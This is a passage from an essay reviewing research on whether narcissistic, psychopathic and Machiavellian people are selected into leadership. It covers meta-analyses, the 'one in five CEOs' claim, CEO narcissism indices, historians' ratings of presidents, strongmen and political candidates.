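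The two stages therefore have opposing effects, somewhat like the aggression and ungenerosity of Anderson's disagreeable employees. Business would seem to reward kindness if we looked only at the boards' choices, and to do the opposite if we looked only at the candidates. However, "aggressive" is a compliment on ghSMART's forms, and the people it describes need not be callous. The firm also graded integrity, but of the 30 characteristics it was the least related to the overall impression of a candidate, perhaps because nearly everyone got a good grade for it.

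Some of the respectfulness may also be feigned. Two senior ghSMART executives used the finding to advise job seekers to come across as likable. A Machiavellian can follow that advice as well as anyone, and a board that meets him a few times may not notice that he is pretending.

Marginal Revolution's *Have CEOs changed?* (2024) describes a follow-up study by Decressin, Kaplan and Sorensen of more than 4,900 assessments going back to 2001. After the 2008 financial crisis, both the candidates and the people boards hired were less interpersonal, less charismatic and more focused on execution than before. The decline in charisma would presumably hurt narcissists, while cold but efficient managers might benefit from all these changes.

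## Meta-analyses of dark traits and leadership

A study of 300 people can't reliably tell a correlation of 0.05 from one of 0.15, although by the selection formula the second would set leaders three times as far apart from everyone else. A meta-analysis reduces this uncertainty by pooling studies. Researchers collect all the studies they can find on a question, preferably including unpublished ones, and average the correlations, giving larger samples more weight. They usually also correct for unreliable measurement. People answer the same questionnaire a little differently on different days, and observers disagree about who led a discussion. This noise makes the observed correlation smaller than the true one. The usual correction is

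corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the trait measure × reliability of the leadership measure),

where a reliability of 1 means no noise at all. For example, a common narcissism questionnaire has a reliability of about 0.87 and ratings by peers about 0.61. An observed correlation of 0.12 then becomes 0.12 / 0.73, or 0.16.

### Narcissism

In *Narcissism and Leadership*, Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015) pooled 18 samples with 3,131 people. The average correlation between narcissism and emerging as a leader was 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.15), or 0.16 after correction. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, which can inflate an average, but the unpublished samples gave nearly the same corrected correlation (0.14) as the published ones (0.17).

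The result is mostly about first impressions. Twelve of the 18 samples were undergraduates, and when a group had met several times, the researchers used only the ratings from the first meeting. The corrected correlation was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known the person longer. Only five samples involved longer acquaintance, so the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the decline that Ong and colleagues saw in their student groups. None of the samples measured promotions. "Emergence" meant that others rated someone as having led an exercise, having leadership potential or being the leader they would prefer.

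Grijalva and colleagues then tested whether extraversion could account for the link between narcissism and leadership emergence. Narcissists tend to be extraverted (a corrected correlation of 0.55, from 42 samples), and an earlier meta-analysis had found that extraverts tend to emerge as leaders (0.33). If narcissism had no effect of its own, its expected correlation with emergence would be 0.55 × 0.33, or 0.18. The observed correlation was slightly lower. With extraversion held constant, the relation between narcissism and emergence was practically zero (−0.03).

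So groups seem to pick outgoing people and get some extra narcissists as a result. This is only a limited objection to the selection claim, because the group has a narcissist in charge either way. It also doesn't show that a desire for power doesn't help people become leaders. Extraversion includes assertiveness, so holding it constant also removes part of the effect of habitually taking charge. In Brunell and colleagues' student groups, a desire for power still predicted leadership with the Big Five held constant.

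Narcissists were no better or worse at leading, on average. In 32 samples with 5,593 people, the corrected correlation between narcissism and leadership effectiveness was 0.03. More narcissistic leaders tended to rate themselves as more effective, with a correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.04 for ratings by their supervisors.

The average can also be near zero if moderate narcissism helps and high narcissism hurts. Grijalva and colleagues checked this in six samples totaling 1,713 working Americans. The relation curved downward at the extremes in every sample, but significantly in only two. The pooled effect was −0.06, with an interval from −0.11 to −0.01, which is a shallow curve. If narcissism scores follow a bell curve, supervisors would rate someone two standard deviations above or below average about 0.17 standard deviations lower than someone with an average score. Promoting people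 on results would therefore remove very few extreme narcissists.

*Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025), a meta-analysis from Virginia Tech, pooled 24 samples with 5,498 people and found a corrected correlation of 0.44 (interval 0.30 to 0.58) between leaders' narcissism and destructive leadership. Followers' narcissism also correlated with destructive leadership, at 0.13. Perhaps people who feel entitled to special treatment are quicker to feel mistreated, in which case some reports of destructive leadership reflect the follower as much as the leader.

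### Psychopathy

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined 92 samples. People with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely than others to emerge as leaders and slightly less effective in the role. They were also less likely to practice transformational leadership, a style in which leaders inspire followers and help them develop.

Men with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to emerge as leaders and were rated slightly more effective. Among women, these tendencies had almost no relationship to emergence and were associated with lower effectiveness ratings. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms call this a double standard, in which people tolerate or even encourage psychopathic tendencies in men but punish them in women. But men and women with the same score may also behave differently.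 Croom (2021), in *12% of corporate leaders are psychopaths*, writes that high-scoring men tend to be dominant, fearless and aggressive, while high-scoring women tend to be unconventional and rebellious. A company that promotes fearless people but not rebels could therefore produce the same difference even if it judged men and women by the same standard.

Iowa State University (2018), where Credé worked, divides psychopathy into boldness, impulsiveness and meanness, and there is no reason to expect these to help a career equally. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, a survey of 3,387 people, compared similar components with the number of leadership positions people had held. The correlation was 0.15 for fearless dominance (roughly, boldness), 0.09 for self-centered impulsiveness and 0.05 for coldheartedness. Coldheartedness, the component that would make a leader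 most like a maximizer, had the weakest link to leadership. Boldness is much closer to assertiveness, and may also be partly a result of leading, since people who have run several committees have had practice at staying calm in front of a hostile audience.

When psychopathic employees get ahead, good work is unlikely to be the reason. *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks* (Roth and Klehe, 2025) pooled 166 samples with 49,350 people and found that those high in psychopathy did their tasks substantially worse, helped colleagues less and did more that harmed the organization. An older review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012), had found only weak relations between psychopathy and work behavior. In the 2025 review, most of the effects were stronger for secondary psychopathy, which is mainly impulsive and antisocial behavior, than for primary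 psychopathy, which is mainly callousness and manipulation. A callous person with good self-control may therefore do less badly at work than the overall results would imply. The strength of the relations also varied with employees' rank, so they may not hold at the top.

Together, these two meta-analyses imply that people who do their jobs worse still become leaders slightly more often. The impression they make on whoever chooses the leaders most likely makes up for their poor performance.

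### Machiavellianism

The largest of these meta-analyses, which Alexander Marbut conducted with Harms and Credé, covered 163 samples and 510,925 people. *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders* (Dolan, 2025) reports its results and includes an interview with Marbut. The meta-analysis found no consistent relation between Machiavellianism and getting a leadership position, looking like a leader or being an effective one. The German employees in Spurk and colleagues' study, among whom Machiavellians were more likely to be leaders, were therefore not typical.

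The correlations with followers' experiences, by contrast, were very strong. Machiavellianism accounted for nearly half of the variation in how well followers rated their relationship with the leader (a correlation of about −0.7) and more than a quarter of the variation in abusive supervision (a little over 0.5). Personality researchers hardly ever see correlations this large between a trait and someone else's experience. Dolan notes that the analysis relied heavily on subjective measures. If the same followers described both the leader's character and the way he treated them, the two descriptions may partly express a single opinion, since an employee who hates his boss will probably call him manipulative and also say that they get along badly.

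Even if the true figures are half as large, it is odd that these leaders don't face consequences for their behavior. Marbut's explanation is that supervisors and peers tend not to know how vicious the worst leaders are, because those leaders mostly mistreat their subordinates. He recommends interviewing subordinates, with absolute anonymity, before judging a manager.

Machiavellians were more candid than their reputation suggests, describing themselves as unethical and inconsiderate. Marbut thinks they succeed by persuading a group to accept their cynical view of the world, not by faking conventional morals. But people may admit things on a questionnaire that they would hide from their boss. Marbut and his colleagues also found that people saw Machiavellian leaders with long tenure as more ethical, possibly because these leaders had changed their organization's norms. A simpler possible explanation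 is that the leaders widely seen as unethical had already left.

### How unusual the top 1 in 1,000 would be

The selection formula turns these correlations into a prediction about leaders. The table assumes that one person in 1,000 reaches the top in a single contest, and that the trait helps in that contest as much as it did in the studies. The narcissism figures come from Grijalva and colleagues, and the others come from the survey of 3,387 people.

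| Trait | Observed correlation with leadership | Average leader, in standard deviations above the pool | Leaders more than 2 standard deviations above the pool's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coldheartedness | 0.05 | 0.17 | 3.3% |
| Narcissism, when raters had known the person a week or more | 0.07 | 0.24 | 3.9% |
| Narcissism, all samples | 0.12 | 0.40 | 5.4% |
| Psychopathy, total score | 0.13 | 0.44 | 5.8% |
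| Fearless dominance | 0.15 | 0.51 | 6.5% |

Without selection, 2.3% of leaders would be in the last column. Among 100 top leaders, about five would be extreme narcissists, compared with two expected by chance, and about a third would be less narcissistic than the average candidate. Machiavellianism has no row because the evidence shows no consistent correlation.

The corrected correlation for narcissism, 0.16, would raise the average difference from 0.40 to 0.54 standard deviations. The 0.54 figure is probably too high, because the correction removes raters' errors of judgment, and the people who choose real leaders make such errors too. Three separate rounds of promotion, each selecting one in ten with a correlation of 0.12, would give a difference of about 0.6. The corrected correlation for extraversion implies that top leaders average 1.1 standard deviations above the pool. If these figures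 hold, top leaders differ from others much more in extraversion than in any of the dark traits.

### One in five chief executives

A much more alarming figure has circulated since September 2016, when Nathan Brooks, a forensic psychologist, presented his doctoral research at a congress in Melbourne. The Australian Psychological Society's press release, *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says*, reported that 21% of 261 "corporate professionals" in supply chain management had clinically significant levels of psychopathic traits, about the same share as in prisons. Newspapers presented the finding as if it were about more senior people. City AM's *One in five chief executives are psychopaths, study says* mentioned the 261 corporate professionals in the text under its headline, but supply chain professionals are usually not chief executives.

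Brooks and his colleague Katarina Fritzon also published a review article suggesting that up to one in five corporate executives showed the hallmarks of a psychopath. The journal retracted it in June 2017. According to Retraction Watch (2018), Fritzon had paraphrased part of another student's dissertation that she was examining, and said she had mistaken it for a draft by Brooks. The disputed passage described an existing theory, so the retraction has no bearing on whether the 21% figure was right.

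The same team, Croom, Fritzon and Brooks, later studied two groups of executives, one made up entirely of procurement executives, in *Personality Pathology and the Dark Side of Buyer–Supplier Relationships* (2021). They found more psychopathic traits than earlier studies had, and a significant relation between psychopathy and seniority. In a commentary the same year, Croom put the share of senior leaders with "a range of psychopathic traits" at 12%, lower than the team's earlier figure. Any such percentage depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses. Procurement executives, who bargain with suppliers, may also differ from executives in general.

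The best-known earlier study used a stricter method. In *Corporate Psychopathy*, Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) assessed 203 managers and professionals from seven companies with the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, which Hare developed and psychologists often use in prisons. A rater uses an interview and background information to score a person on up to 20 items, for a maximum of 40 points. Researchers usually call people psychopathic at 30 or above. Eight of the 203, or 3.9%, reached that score. With so few cases, sampling error alone would allow a true share between about 2% and 8%.

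The average manager was slightly less psychopathic than the average member of a large community sample, and 80% of the managers scored between 0 and 3. But 3% of them reached the equivalent of the cutoff on a shorter version of the checklist, compared with 0.2% of the community sample. The selection formula can't produce this pattern, because it shifts the whole distribution of scores upward. Companies may weed out most people with psychopathic traits but miss a few very skillful ones. The scoring could also explain the pattern. Paul Babiak, who worked for the companies as a consultant, rated all 203 people himself after talking to their colleagues, and no second rater checked the full set. If he scored ordinary managers leniently and those with bad reputations severely, he would have found many people near zero and a few very high.

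Among these 203 people, psychopathy was unrelated to rank (a correlation of 0.02) and to whether the company considered someone high-potential. Yet the more psychopathic managers had considerably worse performance appraisals (−0.41), and their colleagues rated them as much worse team players (−0.71) but better communicators (0.33) with more strategic vision (0.30). These results fit the compensation that the larger meta-analyses imply, in which a good impression offsets bad work, but they could also be a selection effect, because the companies had chosen all of these people for management training. If a company picks people who either perform well or are charming, the poor performers it picks will mostly be charming, even if psychopathy is unrelated to charm in the workforce as a whole.

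Hare rejected the broader use of his results. After a newspaper essay claimed that 10% of Wall Street employees were psychopaths, he said in a statement quoted in Truthdig's *1 in 10 Wall Streeters Is a Psychopath* that the figure had not come from him or his colleagues. He added that one could not generalize even the 4% figure to managers, executives or chief executives, because the sample was neither random nor necessarily representative. WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* describes research that applied Hare's checklist to six men at the center of huge corporate scandals, including Jeffrey Skilling of Enron and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers. All six showed Machiavellian tendencies and scored above the population average for psychopathy, but none reached the threshold.

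A rough calculation shows that the one-in-five claim fits the meta-analyses poorly. If 1% of the public are psychopaths and psychopathy follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.13 with success would mean that about 3% of the most successful 1 in 1,000 people are psychopaths. Reaching 20% would require a correlation of about 0.47, and even Croom's 12% would require about 0.36. These numbers are approximate because the real distribution is lopsided, as Babiak's scores show, but a correlation as weak as the one Landay and colleagues report would not produce a figure near one in five. Headlines making such claims had prompted their study, and Credé said of the idea that psychopaths fill every executive suite that "there is simply no evidence that is the case".

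### Strong selection behind a weak average

The pooled samples consist mostly of students, ordinary employees and middle managers, and a trait may have a different effect when people compete for top jobs. In the executive assessments that Kaplan and Sorensen analyzed, forcefulness helped people become candidates for chief executive but then made boards less likely to choose them, so a single correlation averaged over both stages would have been close to zero.

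Most studies of existing leaders measured personality and position at the same time, so some of the weak positive relation between psychopathy and leadership could be the result of holding a leadership position. This is less of a problem for narcissism, because many studies of leader emergence had people fill out a questionnaire before they joined a group of strangers and chose a leader.

The average correlation can also be weak even if selection is strong in a few industries. Suppose the correlation between psychopathy and promotion is 0.05 in nine industries and 0.5 in a tenth. A meta-analysis with equal numbers of people from each would report an average of just under 0.1, which readers would reasonably call small. In the tenth industry, the top 1 in 1,000 would score on average 1.7 standard deviations above the pool in psychopathy, and more than a third of them would be extreme scorers.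 If that industry were politics or finance, the meta-analytic average would understate psychopathy among people in power.

Meta-analysts can look for such cases by checking whether results vary more between samples than expected by chance. For narcissism and emergence, Grijalva and colleagues found no such variation. This suggests that the correlation is similar across groups of strangers doing exercises, which made up most of the samples. It is little evidence about investment banks or political parties, because a meta-analysis can't detect variation among settings that nobody studied. They did find variation for effectiveness, estimating that the true correlation lies between −0.15 and 0.20 in 80% of settings. Marbut likewise told Dolan that most of the effects of Machiavellianism depended heavily on circumstances.

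Researchers have already separated results by sex. Psychopathic tendencies helped men slightly and women hardly at all, so an average over both somewhat understates selection among men, who hold most top positions and are most of the people competing for them. Other differences will be harder to measure, because a company that promotes its most ruthless managers has little reason to let psychologists test them.

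## Executives and heads of government rated from outside

Presidents and the heads of large companies rarely take personality tests for researchers, and few would answer candidly if the results might leak. Researchers therefore have to judge them from a distance. Some look for possible signs of a trait in public documents. Others ask experts on a leader to fill in a personality questionnaire about that leader.

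### Traces in annual reports

*It's all about me* (Chatterjee and Hambrick, 2007) introduced the best-known index for rating chief executives' narcissism from outside. It combines the prominence of a chief executive's photograph in the annual report and of his name in press releases, his use of "I", "me" and similar words in interviews, and his cash and non-cash pay relative to those of the second-highest-paid executive. The idea is that a narcissist enjoys being visible and thinks he is worth far more than his deputy.

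They calculated the index for 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004, and compared it with what the companies did in later years. According to the American Management Association's summary, companies with more narcissistic chief executives changed strategy more often and made more and larger acquisitions. Their financial results were more often far above or far below the industry average, and their profits fluctuated more. On average, though, they performed no better or worse than other companies.

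These executives take risks like the gambler in a promotion contest, even though they have already been promoted. If they had taken risks only to get promoted, they should have become more cautious afterwards, so they probably like bold moves for some other reason.

The index can't show whether chief executives are more narcissistic than other people. It uses the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, and people in most other jobs have no such photograph, so researchers can only compare chief executives with one another. The index therefore provides evidence about how narcissists behave in power, but little evidence about whether contests for leadership select them.

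### Whether the measures agree

Cragun, Olsen and Wright (2020), in *Making CEO Narcissism Research Great*, combined a meta-analysis with a review of the research that followed. They distinguished the supply of narcissistic candidates from companies' demand for them, which roughly corresponds to self-selection and selection by others. They counted five ways of measuring narcissism in chief executives. More than half of the articles they covered used Chatterjee and Hambrick's index or a variation on it. Other researchers have measured the size of executives' signatures or had psychologists watch videos of the executives.

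Checks of the index against outside ratings have given mixed results. In one early check, five security analysts rated the narcissism of 39 chief executives, and their ratings correlated 0.82 with the index. In another, two psychologists rated 24 chief executives from 76 videos of interviews, and the correlation was 0.84. But both samples were small. The analysts also had only a very short definition of narcissism, and they may well have seen the same photographs and press releases. When another team compared video ratings with the index, the correlation was only 0.40.

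An experiment published in 2020 raised more basic problems with the index. In it, 601 people imagined running one of the 500 largest American companies for three years. Each year they learned whether the company had just done well, moderately or badly, then made the choices that the index measures, such as how large their photograph should be. They also took a standard narcissism questionnaire. Their scores on the index and the questionnaire correlated only moderately, and the same people scored differently on the index after a good year than after a bad one. The researchers found both problems again when they repeated the exercise with 97 managing directors.

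A large photograph of the chief executive may be a result of success as much as a sign of narcissism. Chatterjee and Hambrick partly guarded against this by calculating the index before they measured performance. But a company that has just had an unusually good year often has another unusual one, good or bad, regardless of its chief executive's personality.

The signs in the index also don't reliably correlate with each other, as they should if they all reflect one trait. A review of 43 studies, covering 14,956 chief executives in total, found acceptable evidence of this correlation in only six, which covered about 5% of the executives. The reviewer then carefully followed the original procedure with three new samples and got acceptable results in none of them.

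The relation researchers find between chief executives' narcissism and company performance seems to depend on how they measure narcissism. Kraft (2022), in *The Double-Edged Sword of CEO Narcissism*, proposed that narcissistic chief executives can improve performance by encouraging innovation. Honsová and colleagues (2026) pooled 124 studies and found that the relation was often weak or even negative when executives described themselves, slightly positive when other people rated them, and inconsistent when researchers used indirect signs such as signature size. The raters may have known how the company was doing and seen more confidence and grandeur in successful executives. In *Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company*, from Prague University of Economics and Business, Honsová warns against concluding from such contradictions that narcissism helps some companies and hurts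 others, since the differences may come from the measures.

People who work with an executive might judge him better. *Are Narcissistic CEOs All That Bad?*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a 2020 survey in which directors assessed their own chief executive's personality. Directors have seen him argue and lose his temper, which annual reports don't record. But many of them helped choose him, and if Marbut is right about Machiavellian leaders, they may know little about how he treats his subordinates.

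### Historians on American presidents

Presidents leave far more evidence than chief executives. The psychologists Steven Rubenzer and Thomas Faschingbauer asked 121 biographers and other experts to describe the American presidents through Bill Clinton on a 596-item questionnaire. Each expert described one president or a few, as they had been in the five years before taking office. Rubenzer and Faschingbauer later rated George W. Bush themselves from biographies.

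The questionnaire included a long test of the Big Five but no test of the dark traits. Other researchers later estimated the dark traits from the Big Five answers. A president gets a high score for grandiose narcissism, for example, if experts describe him as assertive and immodest. *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues, 2012) estimated several components of psychopathy this way, and *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism* (Watts, Smith and colleagues, 2013) did the same for narcissism. The table compares the 42 presidents with the public.

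| Trait | Presidents' average, in standard deviations above the public | Agreement between experts on the same president (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Features of narcissistic personality disorder | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| Grandiose narcissism | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Core psychopathic traits, such as guiltlessness and glibness | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Fearless dominance | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Impulsive antisociality | 0.06 | 0.34 |
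| Vulnerable narcissism (the anxious, withdrawn kind) | 0.01 | 0.33 |

Lilienfeld and colleagues concentrated on fearless dominance because it was the only one of their components associated with better ratings of presidents' performance. But the gap on the core psychopathic traits is larger, and guiltlessness would matter more to whether presidents resemble maximizers. This gap is also the least certain, because experts on the same president agreed least about these traits.

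A gap of 0.78 in grandiose narcissism between presidents and the public is compatible with the weak correlations in the meta-analyses because very few people become president. If one person in a million does, a correlation of only 0.16 between narcissism and success would produce this gap under the selection formula. That is the same as Grijalva and colleagues' corrected figure for strangers in groups, but the exact match is luck, because with only 42 presidents the true gap could easily be 0.4 or 1.1. If presidents vary as much as the public does, a gap of 0.78 means that about nine of the 42 were less narcissistic than the average citizen and about five were extreme narcissists.

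The comparison with the public is not quite fair, though. The figures for ordinary people come from a version of the test meant for family, friends and others who know a person well, and they probably give kinder ratings than biographers do. If biographers were harsher about everything, presidents should also have scored higher on impulsive antisociality, and they hardly did. But biographers might be harsher about vanity in particular, because anyone who runs for president is likely to seem vain.

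The experts also knew how every presidency had turned out, and knowing about Watergate could affect how they described Nixon as he was in 1965. Lilienfeld and colleagues reply that the experts were answering questions about ordinary personality and didn't know that anyone would calculate fearless dominance from their answers. Watts and colleagues add that narcissism was associated with both successes and misconduct, so the results can't merely reflect whether experts admired a president.

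These replies address favoritism better than hindsight. An eventful presidency can make a man seem bold in retrospect, and eventful presidencies tend to contain both triumphs and scandals. Presidents rated by more experts, presumably the more famous ones, also scored higher on fearless dominance (r = 0.26). A better test would remove the names from letters and eyewitness accounts that predate each man's presidency, then give the documents to raters who couldn't guess whom they described.

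If the experts managed to describe the earlier years, the presidency itself can't have caused the gap. But many future presidents were already governors, senators or generals in those years, so an earlier office could have changed them. The ratings also leave out the candidates who lost, so it is impossible to tell whether voters preferred narcissists or nearly everyone who runs for president is one.

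Machiavellianism may help leaders impress people more than it helps them lead. Deluga (2001), in *American presidential Machiavellianism*, linked the trait to charisma in presidents. In *Machiavellian Leader Effectiveness*, Bedell, Hunter and colleagues had raters assess the trait from the communications of 120 outstanding leaders in business, politics, the military and religion, and took performance measures from academic biographies. The more Machiavellian leaders had worse outcomes on eight of the 12 measures. All 120 were famous for their achievements, however, so the sample leaves out Machiavellians whose scheming failed and honest people who never got a chance to lead.

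### Strongmen and their rivals

American presidents have to leave office on schedule and face courts and a legislature they don't control. The reply about AI concerns leaders who escape such limits, and Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, studied some who were trying to escape them. They used data in which more than 1,800 scholars rated 157 candidates from 81 elections held worldwide between June 2016 and July 2019. About six scholars rated each candidate shortly after the election on a scale from 0 to 4, with two statements for each trait. Nai and Toros then compared 14 right-wing leaders with autocratic tendencies, including Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán and Donald Trump, with the other 143 candidates.

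| Trait | The 14 strongmen | Other right-wing candidates | All other candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.99 | 2.77 |
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.55 | 2.15 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.45 | 2.18 |

Experts rated the strongmen higher than the other candidates on all three traits, with the largest gap in psychopathy, and lower on agreeableness and emotional stability. But the other candidates did not seem modest either. Narcissism had the highest average of the eight traits in the study, and Emmanuel Macron was among the candidates who scored above 3.5 on it. Leaders do not have to seem extraverted. Angela Merkel, who governed Germany for 16 years, had the lowest score for extraversion and the highest for conscientiousness.

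The experts leaned somewhat to the left, which may have made them harsher toward these leaders. When Nai and Toros compared the strongmen only with other candidates on the right, the gaps shrank by between a third and a half. Part of the original difference therefore came from comparing right-wing leaders with left-wing ones, whether because the experts were biased or because the two groups differ. (In the ratings of American presidents, five of the seven highest scorers on grandiose narcissism were Democrats, so the historians were evidently not just marking down Republicans.)

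A second problem, which comparing candidates within the right doesn't solve, is that the ratings may describe what strongmen do more than what made them do it. Nai and Toros picked the 14 because observers commonly describe them as autocrats. They didn't use the personality ratings to choose them, but the experts who gave those ratings had seen the same news as everyone else. An expert who knows that Rodrigo Duterte boasted of a bloody war on drugs will call him callous, and he is on the list because of that same war.

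Experts can also disagree about a leader's personality while agreeing on his reputation. Seven Belgian political experts who rated Trump on a longer Big Five test agreed poorly on most traits. In Nai and Toros's data, by contrast, the ratings of Trump varied less than those of any other strongman. Their shorter questionnaire may explain the difference, because experts can more easily agree that a politician is quarrelsome than on the details of his personality. Nai and colleagues called Trump "an outlier among the outliers" in another comparison, with 21 populist and 82 mainstream candidates.

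Putin, Erdoğan, Orbán and Benjamin Netanyahu had held power for years when experts rated them, so holding office may have made them more ruthless. But Trump and Jair Bolsonaro had only just won their first presidential elections. Trump's narcissism score of 3.91 was the highest of all 157 candidates, and the presidency can't have caused it, although decades of running his own company might have. Researchers could rate more newcomers when they first win and again after some years in power.

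Because the data include losing candidates, researchers can also use them to study whom voters choose. Nai and Toros cite an earlier analysis by Nai in which candidates rated higher in psychopathy attracted more votes, as did those rated higher in conscientiousness. This supports the claim that elections favor ruthless people, but the experts gave their ratings after the results were in. Knowing who won may have led them to rate a winner as colder and more disciplined than a loser who campaigned the same way.

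### What narcissistic leaders want

Even if the ratings are roughly right, and the top of politics contains many narcissists and some people who are close to psychopathic, the third step of the reply about AI also requires these leaders to behave like maximizers. These studies are among the few relevant to whether they do, because they connect personality with what leaders did in office.

Suppose a company can make an acquisition that is equally likely to gain or lose $1 billion, and the board will dismiss a chief executive who loses that much but won't keep a successful one any longer than it otherwise would. A chief executive who only wanted to keep his job would avoid the deal, and one who only wanted to maximize expected profit would be indifferent to it. If narcissistic chief executives seek out such deals, as the index studies suggest, they must want something else from them, which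 Chatterjee and Hambrick thought was attention.

Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011) examined what makes chief executives take more risk. They expected signs of success, such as good company results and public praise, to make any executive bolder. The more narcissistic executives responded less than others to their company's recent results and more to public praise. Someone who pursued only profit or power would do the opposite, since results are better evidence than praise of whether the next risk will succeed. The finding also means that journalists have some influence over a narcissistic chief executive.

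Good works might help test whether narcissistic chief executives are maximizing admiration. In a meta-analysis of 420 studies, Ronaldo Parente and colleagues found that companies with narcissistic chief executives did more for society and also behaved more irresponsibly. *How institutional context affects narcissistic CEOs' CSR activities* (2025) followed 493 chief executives in 18 countries. Its data broadly fit the prediction that narcissists in economies that rely mostly on markets would give more to charity than their peers but would not do more to make the business itself responsible, while those in economies with more coordination between companies and other groups would do the reverse.

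Someone who wanted admiration would adjust good works to the local audience, and in this case the researchers predicted the pattern beforehand. But an executive who maximized admiration would presumably also avoid irresponsible conduct that could ruin his reputation, unless he was sure nobody would find out. It seems more likely that these executives want admiration, enjoy taking risks and dislike rules, and that these motives sometimes conflict. Even this explanation is tentative, because most of this research uses doubtful measures of narcissism.

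The record of the presidents is just as mixed. Watts and colleagues found that presidents with more grandiose narcissism were more persuasive, took more risks, started more new programs and were more likely to have won the popular vote. They also behaved less ethically and faced more impeachment resolutions. Narcissism was unrelated to winning reelection, and among presidents who served one term or less, the more narcissistic were more likely to have run again and lost.

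Extraversion accounted for most of the good side of narcissism and disagreeableness for most of the bad side, so there may be no single narcissistic drive behind both. Lilienfeld and colleagues found a similar split among presidents. Bold presidents did better in historians' surveys but were no less ethical than others, while impulsive and antisocial ones tolerated more misconduct by their subordinates. Even boldness typically explained only 3% to 6% of the differences in historians' ratings of presidents' performance.

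The experts also judged whether each president put political success ahead of effective policy, which comes close to asking whether he maximized power. Grandiose narcissism explained less than 2% of the variation in their answers. The four presidents who scored highest on this trait clearly loved power, but three of them gave it up at least once when they could have tried to keep it. Lyndon Johnson, who ranked first, withdrew from the 1968 election, although he was unpopular and might have lost. Theodore Roosevelt, who ranked second, kept a promise not to run in 1908, then regretted it and ran against his successor four years later. Andrew Jackson, who ranked third, retired after two terms. Franklin Roosevelt, who ranked fourth, ran four times and died in office.

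The strongmen are a harder case, because many of them have changed laws, pressured courts and threatened journalists in order to stay in power. Some may protect their chance of remaining in power at the expense of nearly everything else. But the ratings measure how callous and vain a leader seems, not what he would sacrifice. One of the 14 strongmen, Serzh Sargsyan of Armenia, took a new post in 2018 that would have extended his rule, but resigned six days later when crowds protested. He was also the only one experts did not rate low on a combined measure of friendliness, discipline and emotional stability.

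## Politicians and candidates who took personality and honesty tests

Ratings of famous leaders such as Lyndon Johnson can't show where in a political career selection happens, because they leave out the many people who thought about running for Congress and didn't. Politicians have to want to run, get a nomination, win, and then win re-election, and a trait that helps at one stage may hurt at another. Citizens, candidates and local politicians are more willing than presidents to take personality and honesty tests, so researchers can study these stages separately.

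### Wanting to run

Political scientists usually measure early political ambition by asking people whether they have ever thought about running for office and whether they feel qualified. In *The Power of the Dark Side*, Julie Blais and Scott Pruysers (2017) found that people who scored higher on narcissism and Machiavellianism had more political ambition. In *The Dark Triad and nascent political ambition*, Peterson and Palmer (2019) also found more ambition among Machiavellians, and found that they were more likely to enjoy particular parts of campaigning. Both studies relied largely on students, most of whom will never run for office. In an announcement by Susquehanna University, Peterson acknowledged this limit and left open whether Machiavellian politicians win more elections.

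A much larger study, *Too honest and humble to run for office* (van de Wardt, Bundi and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 11,610 adults in Canada, Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland. It used HEXACO, a six-trait personality model that resembles the Big Five but adds honesty-humility. People score low on this trait if they are ready to manipulate others or break rules for their own gain, want wealth and status, and feel entitled to special treatment. The common core of the three dark traits is close to low honesty-humility. The table shows the study's estimates for people who are alike in age, education, political interest and several other respects.

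| | Lowest possible honesty-humility | Highest possible honesty-humility | Change from a score of 4.5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had thought about running | 38% | 13% | −6 points |
| Felt at least somewhat qualified | 65% | 29% | −9 points |
| Had received a request to run | 14% | 6% | −2 points |
| Had run for office | 21% | 2% | −3 points |

Scores range from 1 to 7, and the middle half of respondents scored between 4.5 and 6, so the last column shows ordinary differences better than the first two. The figures for feeling qualified are partly true by definition, because modesty is one component of honesty-humility and immodest people presumably feel qualified for most things.

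Having run for office is a more concrete outcome. These estimates roughly imply that people who had run scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower on honesty-humility than otherwise similar people. About one respondent in 15 had run, so the selection formula implies a correlation of about 0.2. This is somewhat stronger than the link between narcissism and leadership in groups of strangers. The true correlation could be higher, because the questionnaire had only four statements per trait and was not very reliable.

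It could also be lower, because van de Wardt and colleagues recruited people through a commercial online panel, and some panel members click through surveys without reading them. Someone who answers at random will average about 4 on honesty-humility, well below the actual average of 5.1, and will often claim to have run for office. Since real candidates are rare, a few hundred careless respondents could produce much of the pattern. The study also found that candidates were less extraverted and less conscientious than other people, and careless answers would produce those results too. The researchers explain the odd result on extraversion differently, suggesting that most of these candidates probably ran for minor offices, where they get little publicity.

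People who scored higher on agreeableness, which in this model includes being slow to anger, were somewhat more likely to have considered running for office and to have run. If the results are right, the typical would-be politician is not a bully. The findings fit someone who is pleasant to deal with but also willing to cut corners. Politics seems to attract kind people too, as Van de Wardt and colleagues mention American research that linked running for office to empathy as well as narcissism.

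### Public jobs in India and Denmark

Dishonest people can lie on a questionnaire about honesty, so economists have instead given students a task in which they can cheat for money, then asked what careers they want. Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, found that Indian students who cheated were more likely to want a government job. More generous students were less likely to want one. The task appears to be a valid measure of dishonesty, since cheating on it also predicted corrupt behavior among government employees. Selecting the most able applicants would not have made the new hires more honest.

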